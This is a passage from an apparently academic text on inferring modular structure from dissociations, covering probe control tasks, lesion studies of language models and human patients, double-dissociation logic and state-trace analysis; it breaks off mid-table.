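Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this second risk. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Such a probe could succeed by recognising the word and memorising its usual label. Their control task assigns each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and uses that label wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label.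 Their measure, selectivity, is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Activations | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
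| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On the first layer, the probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it was far better at memorising. The comparison between layers is more relevant to dissociations. Judged by accuracy alone, the first layer represents parts of speech slightly better than the second, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes it easier for a probe to memorise. A small difference in accuracy between layers may therefore have nothing to do with grammar.

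The amount of training data can also create a false dissociation. When Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on fewer sentences, selectivity for parts of speech rose, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. The same restriction considerably reduced accuracy on the real labels in a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. A researcher with little data could therefore conclude that ELMo represents parts of speech but not sentence structure. Plotting accuracy against the number of training examples for both tasks would correct this error.

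*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) derives a limit on how much a probe can raise its accuracy by memorising its training labels. If the probe can store P bits and its N labels are random and equally often 0 and 1, memorising can raise its accuracy above one half by at most an amount proportional to √(P/N), so quadrupling the number of examples halves the possible gain. The limit assumes that every label is independent, so it gives less protection against memorisation when the same words recur with the same labels, as they do in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

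Control tasks soon led to a measure that counts effort as well as accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice must send labels to Bob, who already has the activations. She sends a first small block without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this until Bob has every label. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total length in bits is

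L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe learns it early and the message is short.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the real labels took 173 kilobits to send and the random ones 302. On the next layer, both accuracies were near their ceiling (97.5% for real labels and 91.9% for random ones), but the random labels took about five times as much effort, measured by message length (515 kilobits against 96).

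*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind Hewitt and Liang's method, that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. Its own probe, which replaces the usual classifier with a prompt to a language model, learned random part-of-speech labels with 74.48% accuracy. This probe had the worst selectivity in the comparison, although another test in the paper pointed the other way. Activations carry information about which word they belong to, and the control task requires only that information. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, so a low value does not show that the probe is too large.

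Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to other cues that a probe might exploit. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probe for statistics about two- and three-word sequences and assign random labels to those sequences as a control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests which hidden states from a model's written reasoning restore a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperform this control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, so they use information beyond position.

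Other papers shuffle the labels of individual examples, which tests something different. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a probe with 107,520 inputs fitted shuffled labels perfectly in training but had an AUROC of 0.492 on test data. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.332 on a three-way task after shuffling. A shuffled label can't be predicted from other examples, so even a very large probe should score at chance on new data. A chance score helps to rule out an error in the evaluation, but it does not show that the probe is selective. Hewitt and Liang's random labels are assigned to words, so they carry over to new sentences that contain the same words.

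The direct way to check whether a dissociation is due to a weak probe is to try a stronger one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares networks trained with two kinds of supervision. In the second layer of a transformer, a linear probe scored 0.961 under one kind and 0.560 under the other. A probe with a hidden layer scored 0.969 and 0.525, so extra capacity did not close the gap.

### Graded lesions in OLMo and OLMoE

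In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce two kinds of aphasia in language models. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out much of the grammar, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The study used OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a related model in which each layer has 64 small subnetworks, called experts. For each token, a router activates 8 of them.

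The researchers fine-tuned each model on 313 samples from patients with Broca's aphasia and, separately, on 63 from patients with Wernicke's. They ranked the experts in OLMoE, and groups of neurons in OLMo, by how much their weights contributed during this training. To make a lesion, they overwrote the highest-ranked 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% with random weights. As a baseline, they made lesions of the same size in randomly chosen places.

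They then gave the models the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, that work as text. The test combines spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a score out of 100, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. Intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. Larger lesions lowered the score further, and targeted lesions lowered it more than random ones of the same size. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions eventually produced similarly low scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesions did more harm, and the gap was widest at a lesion size of around 2%.

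Unequal amounts of general damage could explain all of these results. The random lesions covered as many units as the targeted ones, but the units that contributed most to fine-tuning may also matter most for any kind of text. If so, overwriting them would remove more of a single shared resource. This could also explain the difference between the two kinds of lesion in OLMoE, since the experts on the Wernicke list may be more important in general.

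A single dissociation also requires scores on two tasks, and the lesion curves show only the combined score. The clinical cutoff adds little evidence, because the intact models scored at most about one point above it. Wang and colleagues do give examples of different behaviour. OLMoE with a Broca lesion answered only "Yes" when asked how it was, while Wernicke lesions tended to produce repetitive or irrelevant text. One prompt is not enough to establish a pattern. A better test would enlarge the random lesions until they lowered the total score as much as the targeted ones, and then compare scores on the four parts of the battery.

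Roll and colleagues came closer to this test by scoring 21 symptoms separately. Feed-forward lesions caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses and attention lesions in 56.8%, so the two did similar amounts of damage overall. But feed-forward lesions led more often to vague or off-topic text, and attention lesions to problems with fluency and sound-like errors. This difference persisted when they compared lesions that produced similar numbers of symptoms or outputs of similar length. They acknowledge that the matching was imperfect, but a difference in severity explains these results much less well than it explains the OLMo results.

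Their data also count against the clinical labels. Speech-language experts marked symptoms in a subset of the texts, and 50 of 306 human samples fitted the template for a classical aphasia syndrome, while none of the 255 language-model samples did. Some lesions still resembled one human type more than another, which partly supports the earlier finding.

### Truth probes on harder tasks

Poulis and colleagues designed their truth-probe experiments to vary task difficulty. They used plain and negated sentences about cities, statements that join two facts, statements that require counting, and equations with one, two or three operations. They trained a separate probe for each task at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on held-out examples of the same task.

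| Task | Training examples | How well probes read truth |
|---|---|---|
| One city fact, plain or negated | 1,116 | Almost perfectly, from early or middle layers |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 1,116 | Almost perfectly, from early or middle layers |
| "Exactly 2" of two listed cities are in a country | 1,400 | Almost perfectly, from early or middle layers |
| An exact number of five listed cities are in a country | 1,400 | Only in late layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8 |
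| Equation with one operation | 700 | Well, but only in late layers |
| Equation with two or three operations | 700 | Late, and worse with each added operation |

The layer at which a statement's truth becomes readable seems to depend on how much work the statement requires, not on its subject. At layer 12, the probe for one-operation equations had an AUROC of only about 0.65, while probes for simple facts were already close to perfect. This gap alone is weak evidence of a dissociation between factual and arithmetic truth, because truth also becomes readable late in the counting task, which uses the same knowledge about cities as the simpler factual tasks. A probe trained on one-operation equations also had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks at layer 25, which would be surprising if the network kept factual and arithmetic truth entirely apart.

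Two other explanations for the weaker probes are less plausible. The counting probe had more training examples than the probes for simple facts, so a shortage of data does not explain its lower score. Poulis and colleagues note that harder statements are also longer, but length alone would probably have produced a steadier decline as they added cities to the list one at a time. Almost all of the decline came between two cities and three, and very little came between three and five. With two cities, a model can check whether both are in the country instead of counting, but a third city removes that shortcut.

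The number of operations is only one source of difficulty in arithmetic. False equations miss the right answer by at most 10, so a rough estimate will often fail to expose them. The probes for equations also had the least training data. The labels record only whether each statement is true, and the study did not check whether the model classifies it correctly. If Llama cannot evaluate an equation with three operations in one pass, a probe cannot find the equation's truth value in its activations. Restricting the test to equations that the model classifies correctly would separate a failure to compute the answer from a failure to represent the equation's truth along a direction.

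Difficulty poorly explains one further result. At layer 25, the probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while the probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Both probes read the same activations, after the same number of steps, so the network's resources cannot account for the difference. The two directions must pick up different things. This does not mean that the model has two representations of truth, because the more successful probe may rely on a feature of the counting task that merely accompanies truth. Probes in this study sometimes do rely on such features, as the failure on negated sentences in early layers showed.

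### When a single dissociation still counts

If two tasks are equally difficult, difficulty cannot explain why damage affects only one of them. But in the worked example, an intact system scores 1 on both tasks, so a researcher who matched them by intact performance would wrongly treat them as equally difficult. The tasks need to match where neither score is at its ceiling, preferably at several levels of damage.

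The strictest match compares different attempts at the same problem. Several studies have reported that probes can predict, from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning, whether it will solve a mathematics problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, asks whether such probes read the progress of the attempt or only the difficulty of the problem. An AUROC compares successful attempts with failed ones, and each pair comes either from one problem or from two. If λ is the share of pairs that come from one problem, then

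AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between problems)

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at it, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. If a study uses only one attempt per problem, λ is 0 and difficulty alone could produce any result the study reports.

Bulut tested this on 128 problems, each with 256 attempts by a small reasoning model. After four tokens, a probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but only 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. On a separate set of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, predicting each attempt's outcome using only the success rate of other attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873. A probe trained after subtracting each problem's average activation still reached 0.556 within problems at 32 tokens. Difficulty cannot explain this small remaining effect, which came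 mostly from a few problems that the model rarely failed.

A single dissociation is also good evidence when the harder task is spared. KF, for example, learned normally even though his injury had impaired his short-term memory, on which learning depended in the accepted model. Davies describes another patient, GR, who read "daughter" as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman" after a missile injury to the brain. According to theories at the time, readers must turn a printed word into sound before they can reach its meaning. GR got none of the sounds in "guilty" right, but his answer was clearly related to its meaning. Reading for meaning therefore could not have depended on turning the word into sound, which he was unable to do.

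"Harder" has to mean more than a lower score in healthy people. Suppose one task scores r, as before, and another scores min(0.8, 4r). In an intact system, where r = 1, the second task looks harder because it scores 0.8 while the first scores 1. When damage reduces r to 0.5, the second task still scores 0.8, but the first falls to 0.5. The task that looked harder is spared even though both depend on the same resource. The cases of KF and GR were persuasive because, according to the theories they challenged, the spared ability depended on the impaired one. A defender of the old memory model could still reply that learning needs only a little short-term memory, but would then give up much of what the model claimed.

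Poulis and colleagues' tasks would allow a similar test in a language model. Judging that two facts about cities are both true requires judging each one. Suppose an ablation ruined a model's judgments of single facts but left its judgments of pairs intact, with neither score at a ceiling or floor. A shortage of a resource needed for single facts would not explain that result unless the model could judge pairs some other way.

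## Double dissociations and their rival explanations

When a patient can no longer do a hard task but can still do an easy one, the difference in difficulty may be the whole explanation. Difficulty explains much less if a second patient can still do the hard task but not the easy one. Teuber argued in 1955 that researchers should look for such pairs, which he called double dissociations. Psychologists still disagree about how much they prove.

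### Teuber's argument

Teuber wanted to know what the temporal lobes do. Damage to both makes it hard to tell things apart by sight. But Davies points out that this leaves open whether other areas also help with visual discrimination, and whether the temporal lobes do anything else. Lashley's experiments on rats showed why both questions matter. Damage to one visual area, and to no other, abolished a rat's learned response to brightness. Damage to the same area also abolished its memory of a maze, but so did an equally large injury anywhere else in the cortex.

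In Teuber's definition of a double dissociation, patient A performs normally on task I, such as telling objects apart by touch, but is impaired on task II, such as telling them apart by sight. Patient B, whose lesion is in a different place, shows the reverse pattern.

Patient A's trouble with visual discrimination suggests that this ability depends on a brain area that includes the site of A's lesion. Patient B can still discriminate by sight, which suggests that the area does not extend as far as B's lesion. B's trouble with touch counters the objection that touch simply withstands brain damage better than sight. Together, the two patients suggest that the site of A's lesion serves sight and not touch, and that the site of B's lesion serves touch and not sight. The site of A's lesion might still serve other functions. For example, Teuber had no evidence about whether the temporal lobes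 also help people tell patterns of sound apart.

Teuber called a double dissociation "what is needed for conclusive proof". The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz disagreed in 1968 and later described the inference as "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

Researchers more interested in the mind than the brain later dropped the requirement that the lesions be in different places. HM and KF form a double dissociation in this looser sense, since HM kept his short-term memory but could not learn, while KF learned normally with a badly impaired short-term memory. KF's case did most to overturn the old hierarchical model of memory. On its own, however, it fits a model with the hierarchy reversed, in which repeating digits requires everything that learning requires and more. HM's case rules out that model, so the two cases together favoured one in which each kind of memory depends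 on something the other does not need.

### How one resource can produce a double dissociation

Whether results from two patients overcome the objection about difficulty depends on which scores one compares. Davies, following Shallice, distinguishes two patterns. In a within-case double dissociation (DD1), patient A does significantly better on task I than on task II, and patient B shows the reverse. In a between-case double dissociation (DD2), A does significantly better than B on task I, and B does significantly better than A on task II.

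A resource artefact can produce DD1. Suppose a single component performs both tasks, and let r be the share of its resource that survives an injury. Performance on task II falls steadily as r falls, while performance on task I holds up under mild damage and then collapses as the damage increases.

| Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (healthy) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 (patient A, mild damage) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
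| 0.4 (patient B, severe damage) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A does better on task I than on task II, and B does the reverse, although neither task's score ever rises as the resource shrinks. But A beats B on both tasks because it has lost less of the resource.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, found such a crossing in a small simulated network. He trained the network on regular items, which followed a rule, and irregular items, which it had to memorise, and presented some items 20 times as often as others. As he weakened all the connections together, the performance curves for frequent irregular items and rare regular items crossed.

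A single resource cannot produce DD2 if having more of it never lowers performance on either task. Let f(r) be the score on task I and g(r) the score on task II. If f(r_A) > f(r_B), then r_A > r_B, because A could not have scored higher with the same amount or less. If g(r_B) > g(r_A), then r_B > r_A for the same reason. These two conclusions contradict each other. HM and KF show DD2, since HM was better than KF at repeating digits and KF was better than HM at learning.

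The proof fails if one score rises with the resource while the other falls. Kadlec and van Rooij's *Beyond Existence* shows that a crossed pattern is enough to reject a single process only if both tasks respond to that process in the same direction. Otherwise, rejecting it requires a stronger pattern called a reversed association.

Probes can easily violate this condition. On the rival trials in Jayabahu's game, a probe's AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer always sum to one, so each probe provides only one independent number. Yet if we treat the ally-fitted and mixed-fitted probes as the patients and the two labels as the tasks, their scores in the trained Gemma models form an almost perfect DD2.

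### When a difference between scores is large enough

Both definitions require significant differences, but a patient usually has only one score on each task. John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite solve this by comparing the gap between the patient's scores with the gaps found in healthy people.

To do this, one first expresses each score as a number of standard deviations from the healthy average. If healthy people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the gap between them has a standard deviation of

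√(2 − 2ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.89, so a gap of 0.2 is ordinary. Scores of 0.2 and 2.5 standard deviations below average give a gap of 2.3, about 2.6 times the gap's standard deviation, which would be rare in a healthy person. When the control group is small, the test must also allow for error in the averages and standard deviations estimated from it. Crawford and Garthwaite published an improved version, the Revised Standardized Difference Test, in 2005.

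The test guards against trivial gaps but not resource artefacts. Both patients in the table above could pass it because it compares scores within each patient, while DD2 requires comparisons between patients.

Even what Shallice calls a classical double dissociation, in which each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, can fall short of DD2. Suppose the lowest normal score on task II is 0.80, and A scores 0.79 while B scores 0.81. Only B counts as normal, but measurement error could easily account for the difference. A may really have slightly more of the resource than B, and if performance on task I drops steeply at that level of damage, this small advantage could put A far ahead on task I.

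### The premises of the argument

Suppose that two patients do show DD2. Concluding that the tasks depend on separate modules requires the three assumptions that Davies sets out and two more premises:

1. Modularity: the healthy mind consists of somewhat independent components.
2. Universality: before their injuries, both patients had the same components, connected in the same way.
3. Subtractivity: the injuries weakened or removed components but did not add or rearrange any.
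4. Separate damage: an injury can affect one component and leave another working.
5. No rival explanation: only damage to separate modules, each needed for just one of the tasks, could have produced the scores.

If all five hold, the healthy mind has one module required for task I but not task II, and another required for task II but not task I.

Universality allows people to differ in how well a component works but not in which components they have. A patient who finds a new way of doing a task does not necessarily violate subtractivity, because he may be using intact components differently. Relearning is a more serious problem. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that reads single words and then retrained it. Immediately after the damage, the network showed only a trace of surface dyslexia, in which uncommon irregular words are read worst. Retraining turned this trace into a strong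 dissociation. Patients often improve after an injury, so their scores may also partly reflect how the system relearned.

The assumption that modules can be damaged separately is about the brain as well as the mind. Medler (2005) relates it to what the psychologist Martha Farah called the "locality assumption", and gives Broca's and Wernicke's patients as a classic double dissociation. Broca's patients understood speech fairly well but could not speak, while Wernicke's could speak but understood little. Coltheart accepts that the mind could have separate modules that do not occupy separate locations in the brain. Almost any injury would then affect all of them, so patients' scores would not reveal the modules.

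The fifth premise is the weakest. Several kinds of system can produce DD2 without a separate module for each task.

### Shared modules and blind spots

Two tasks can share most of their modules and still dissociate in both directions if each also needs something the other does not. They can even do so when they share every module. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, imagines a system that names rectangles and ovals. Both shapes pass through the same two modules, but the first processes rectangles more easily than ovals, and the second does the opposite.

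Suppose, for example, that a rectangle needs 0.3 of the first module's resource and 0.7 of the second's, while an oval needs 0.7 of the first's and 0.3 of the second's.

| | First module | Second module | Names rectangles | Names ovals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Patient A | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Patient B | 1 | 0.5 | No | Yes |

This is DD2, and more of either resource never makes performance worse. But neither module is specific to one shape, since destroying either would abolish both abilities. As Glymour says, such a result supports two distinct modules but does not show that either task can be done with only one of them. Enlarging each lesion until it destroyed the module would show whether each task needs both modules. An experimenter can do this to a network, but a neurologist is limited to the injuries patients happen to have.

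Shallice gives an example of a double dissociation without relevant modules. One person has a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of gaze but sees perfectly at 9 degrees, and another has the reverse. It makes little sense to assign the cells for these two places to different functional units, because the cells lie on one continuous map of the visual field.

A similar result can follow from geometry alone when a researcher ablates directions in a network's activations. If two probe directions are perpendicular, ablating either one sets that probe's score to zero and leaves the other's unchanged, whether or not the network processes them separately.

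### Plaut's network

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a network that he and Shallice had built to read words aloud through their meanings. It modeled deep dyslexia, in which a person might read "forest" as "tree". Two patients with reading disorders, CAV and PW, had shown a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words. CAV read 55% of abstract words correctly but only 36% of concrete ones, whereas PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones.

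The network, as Bullinaria describes it, had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. One hidden layer of 10 units connected letters to meanings, and another of the same size connected meanings to sounds. "Clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units, which moved a rough pattern of activity towards a learned meaning. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words and gave the concrete words more features of meaning than the abstract ones.

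Removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the first hidden layer severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words more than abstract ones. Yet the network used both sets of connections to read both kinds of word.

The connections from the letters produce a first approximation to a word's meaning, and the clean-up units refine it. Concrete words have more features, and those features tend to occur together, so the network learns stronger clean-up for them. A concrete word can recover from a poor first approximation but depends more on clean-up, while an abstract word depends more on an accurate first approximation. This is Glymour's arrangement of two shared parts with opposite demands, but here training produced it.

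The title *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* may be misleading. Bullinaria argues that Plaut's findings are consistent with his own and that they disagree only about whether to call the two damaged locations "modules". He would prefer researchers to describe their models and avoid the word. Plaut's network refutes the claim that each task must have its own module, but its two sets of connections have different functions, so it does not show that a uniform system would produce the same result.

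Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) later removed some of this structure. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, they connected letters directly to 113 features of meaning, with no hidden layer, and connected the features to one another. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, then made ten copies of each network and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections.

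When the researchers damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most copies of the network did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the features almost always hurt concrete words more. The researchers conclude that lesions in one place can produce a double dissociation, and that some division of labour emerges even in this simple network.

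This evidence is weaker than it seems because the study counted a network as selectively impaired if its average error was larger for one kind of word, even if the gap was not significant. Many of the networks that went against the trend could therefore fail Crawford and Garthwaite's test. The average difference between the two lesion sites, which closely matches Plaut's result, is more convincing.

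A network can also show a double dissociation when only one setting changes. Sibley and Kello, in *Surface and Phonological Dyslexia*, report two networks that reproduce the double dissociation between irregular words and made-up ones, with no separate parts for whole words and for the sounds of letters. Davies describes related simulations that varied the input gain, a number γ that multiplies the total signal entering each hidden unit:

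total input = γ × Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activity of each incoming unit and wᵢ is the strength of its connection. During training, γ was 1. Lowering it afterwards made the network better at new items than at irregular ones, and raising it had the opposite effect. The proof that one resource cannot produce DD2 does not apply, because it assumes that more of the resource never makes performance worse.

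### Double dissociations by chance

Plaut could explain why his two lesions had different effects. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that chance alone may produce a double dissociation. They trained a network with a single hidden layer to produce the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs. They then lesioned one trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a different random 3% of its connections.

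Most lesions had moderate effects, but the scores formed a skewed bell curve with long tails. Some lesions badly impaired irregular nouns and largely spared regular verbs, while others did the reverse. Researchers who saw only two of these extreme cases might propose a separate mechanism for each kind of word. Juola and Plunkett suspect that something similar happens in medicine, because the patients who get written up are the unusual ones.

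Some of the variation may come from the small number of irregular nouns. The network had only 26 to learn and got 20 of them right before any damage, so each additional error lowered its score on them by 5% of the undamaged level. Some lesions improved performance on a category, contrary to the assumption that damage never helps.

Bullinaria raises a more general doubt about networks with few hidden units, where removing one unit can cause large and erratic changes, so a single unit may act like a module. He and Nick Chater found that double dissociations in their small networks became single ones as they enlarged the networks, with regular items surviving damage better than irregular ones. Reliable results may require tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task does. Juola and Plunkett used 200 hidden units but did not test whether their double dissociations would persist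 in a larger network.

Plunkett and Bandelow, in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 13,720 lesions that each removed 1% of the connections. Under their strictest definition, a network's performance on one kind of word had to stay at 95% or more of the original level while performance on another fell to 50% or less. By this standard, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, and just one did the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen lesions form a double dissociation is therefore

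2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

Two patients chosen at random would almost never show this double dissociation, but researchers do not choose patients at random. If the rarer pattern really occurs once in 13,720 lesions, a new set of 13,720 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one example, and it would almost certainly contain the more common pattern too. Researchers who searched the whole set would then probably find a double dissociation. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single case, but it shows that the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many patients researchers examined to find the pair.

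Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a theory with one route for all verbs must predict that one kind of dissociation is more common, whereas a theory with separate routes need not. Comparing how many patients show each kind may therefore be more informative than finding one patient of each kind.

### What the sceptics deny

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. They also say that interpreting one requires assuming "selective influence", roughly that an injury or an experimental change can act on one process alone. They say most psychologists would reject this assumption.

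*What do double dissociations prove?* (Van Orden, Pennington and Stone, 2001) objects to how researchers choose their cases. A convincing double dissociation needs "pure" patients, each with only the deficit in question, but which patients count as pure depends on which modules the researcher already assumes. In research on reading, it argues, this has led to a continual search for purer cases and an ever longer list of modules.

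Glymour asks what researchers could learn from patients' abilities, even with an ideal method. He assumes that all healthy people have the same network of modules, that injuries only delete parts of it, and that every possible pattern of damage eventually turns up. He counts a method as successful if it eventually settles on the right network, even if nobody can tell when it has. On these assumptions, researchers can use evidence from patients to answer many questions about how the mind is organised.

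Suppose, for example, that people can take in a word by reading or hearing it and can respond by saying or writing it. In one theory, all four combinations pass through a single central module. A patient who has lost only the ability to write words that he hears would refute this theory. He can still say words that he hears, so his hearing and the central module work, and he can still write words that he reads, so his writing works too. The theory includes no other part whose damage could explain his deficit.

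The refutation fails if some combinations demand more of the central module than others. If writing down heard words demands the most, slight damage to the module could remove only that ability. Glymour concludes that identifying modules from such data is "hopeless" unless researchers already know a good deal about the demands of each task. He still thinks the field is worthwhile, but that it depends on making a good case about those demands.

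*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concludes that even in a modular system, double dissociations typically do not reveal what the modules are.

### Davies's reply

Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not entail separate modules, but he denies that neuropsychologists ever relied on such a deduction. He finds it hard to find texts where they clearly claim a special rule of inference. Shallice himself complained in 1988 that some explanations had come to be treated as "almost having the force of a logical inference". In Davies's view, the argument was always an inference to the best explanation. Scientists list the plausible explanations and choose the one most probable or that would explain the most, so a new counterexample adds an explanation to the list but does not discredit the method.

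Research on reading provides an example of a double dissociation. Patient KT could read every regular word and made-up word but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. The dual-route theory explains KT's errors by damage to a route that looks up whole words, and WB's by damage to a route that turns letters into sounds by rule.

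Mark Seidenberg and Jay McClelland challenged the assumption behind this theory in 1989. They trained a single network on 2,897 short words, and it learned to pronounce more than 97% of them, including irregular ones. It was worse than people at made-up words, but a successor that Plaut and colleagues built in 1996 did about as well as healthy adults. Later versions of the network theory added a second route through meaning. Readers can use both routes for irregular words, so the double dissociation no longer requires a separate module for each kind of word. Researchers now have to compare the two theories on other evidence, such as how reading relates to knowledge of meanings.

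Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how a double dissociation (DD) can favour one theory over another. If T₂ is a theory with two routes and T₁ is a theory with one, then

P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The last ratio compares how probable the theories were before the evidence. The ratio before it, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the evidence favors one theory over the other.

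To illustrate, Davies imagines a brain with only two locations and assigns a probability to finding a double dissociation in each situation:

| Location of the two patients' lesions | One route | Two routes, both spread across the brain | Two routes, each in its own location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Same | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |

If both rows are equally likely, and so are both arrangements of two routes, P(DD | T₂) is the average of the last four numbers, 0.0255, and the likelihood ratio is 25.5. Learning that the lesions are in different places leaves only the first row and raises the ratio to 50.5, so Teuber's original requirement about location would roughly double the ratio. This advantage disappears if the two routes are as likely to have swapped places between the patients as to be in the same places in both.

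Even a ratio of 25.5 may not make the rival theory more probable than the one-route theory. If other evidence had already made the one-route theory 100 times as probable as its rival, it would still be about four times as probable afterwards.

### What the reply concedes

Davies answers the charge that neuropsychologists made an invalid deduction, but gives up Teuber's claim to conclusive proof. Davies also does not answer Glymour's challenge directly, saying instead that patients' scores need only add support for one theory over another, not provide a method of discovering the right one.

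The size of that shift depends on probabilities that researchers seldom know. A theory of the mind does not by itself predict any double dissociation, because the prediction also depends on where the modules lie in the brain and which injuries occur. Davies chose the probabilities in his example for illustration. For a real pair of patients, researchers would also have to account for having searched for such a pair.

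How strongly a double dissociation supports a theory of separate modules depends just as much on the rival theory. Separate modules may make the dissociation far more probable than a single network that suffers random damage would. Their advantage over Plaut's network may be small or absent, because lesions at that network's two sites readily produce the same pattern. Davies warns that evidence for a theory over one competitor need not favour it over the others.

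The reply also doesn't give double dissociations a special status. Chater argues that even a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. His example is patients who read real words well but not made-up ones, a pattern that some networks reproduce poorly.

If performance on neither task ever falls as a resource grows, it follows deductively from DD2 that differences in that resource alone cannot explain the scores. More than one quantity must therefore vary, but the further conclusion that there are separate modules is an inference to the best explanation.

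The ablations by Palit and colleagues illustrate the difference. One ablation damaged the toxicity probe's score but spared the model's next tokens, and the other did the reverse. This is DD2, so a single resource that supports both readouts cannot explain it. The crossed pattern alone cannot show whether the two ablated sets of features are separate modules or parts of a shared system on which the readouts make unequal demands.

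## State-trace analysis: counting how many things vary

A between-case double dissociation (DD2) shows that more than one quantity varies, provided that neither score falls as a quantity grows. State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, extends this reasoning from two patients to any number of conditions. A researcher plots one score against the other, with one point for each condition, and asks whether a single hidden quantity could have produced all the points.

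The ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC, is a simple example of a state trace. It plots the share of positive examples a classifier accepts against the share of negative examples it accepts, as its threshold moves. Only the threshold varies, so the points lie on one curve. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, which applies state-trace analysis to people's ratings of sentences, describes a state trace as a generalization of the ROC curve.

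### Input and output functions

Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, divide an experiment into two steps. An input function f turns the conditions into a value of a hidden parameter θ, and two output functions turn θ into scores:

θ = f(conditions)

score I = g₁(θ), score II = g₂(θ)

For a patient, the condition might be an injury and θ the amount of a resource left after it. The output functions are then performance/resource curves. Researchers rarely know any of these functions, and the method does not estimate them. As θ changes, the point (g₁(θ), g₂(θ)) moves along a curve. If two parameters vary independently, the points can spread over an area.

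A curve is monotonic if it never changes direction, so that it only rises or only falls, apart from flat stretches. Ashby and Bamber distinguish four types of plot:

| Plot | Appearance | Can one parameter produce it? |
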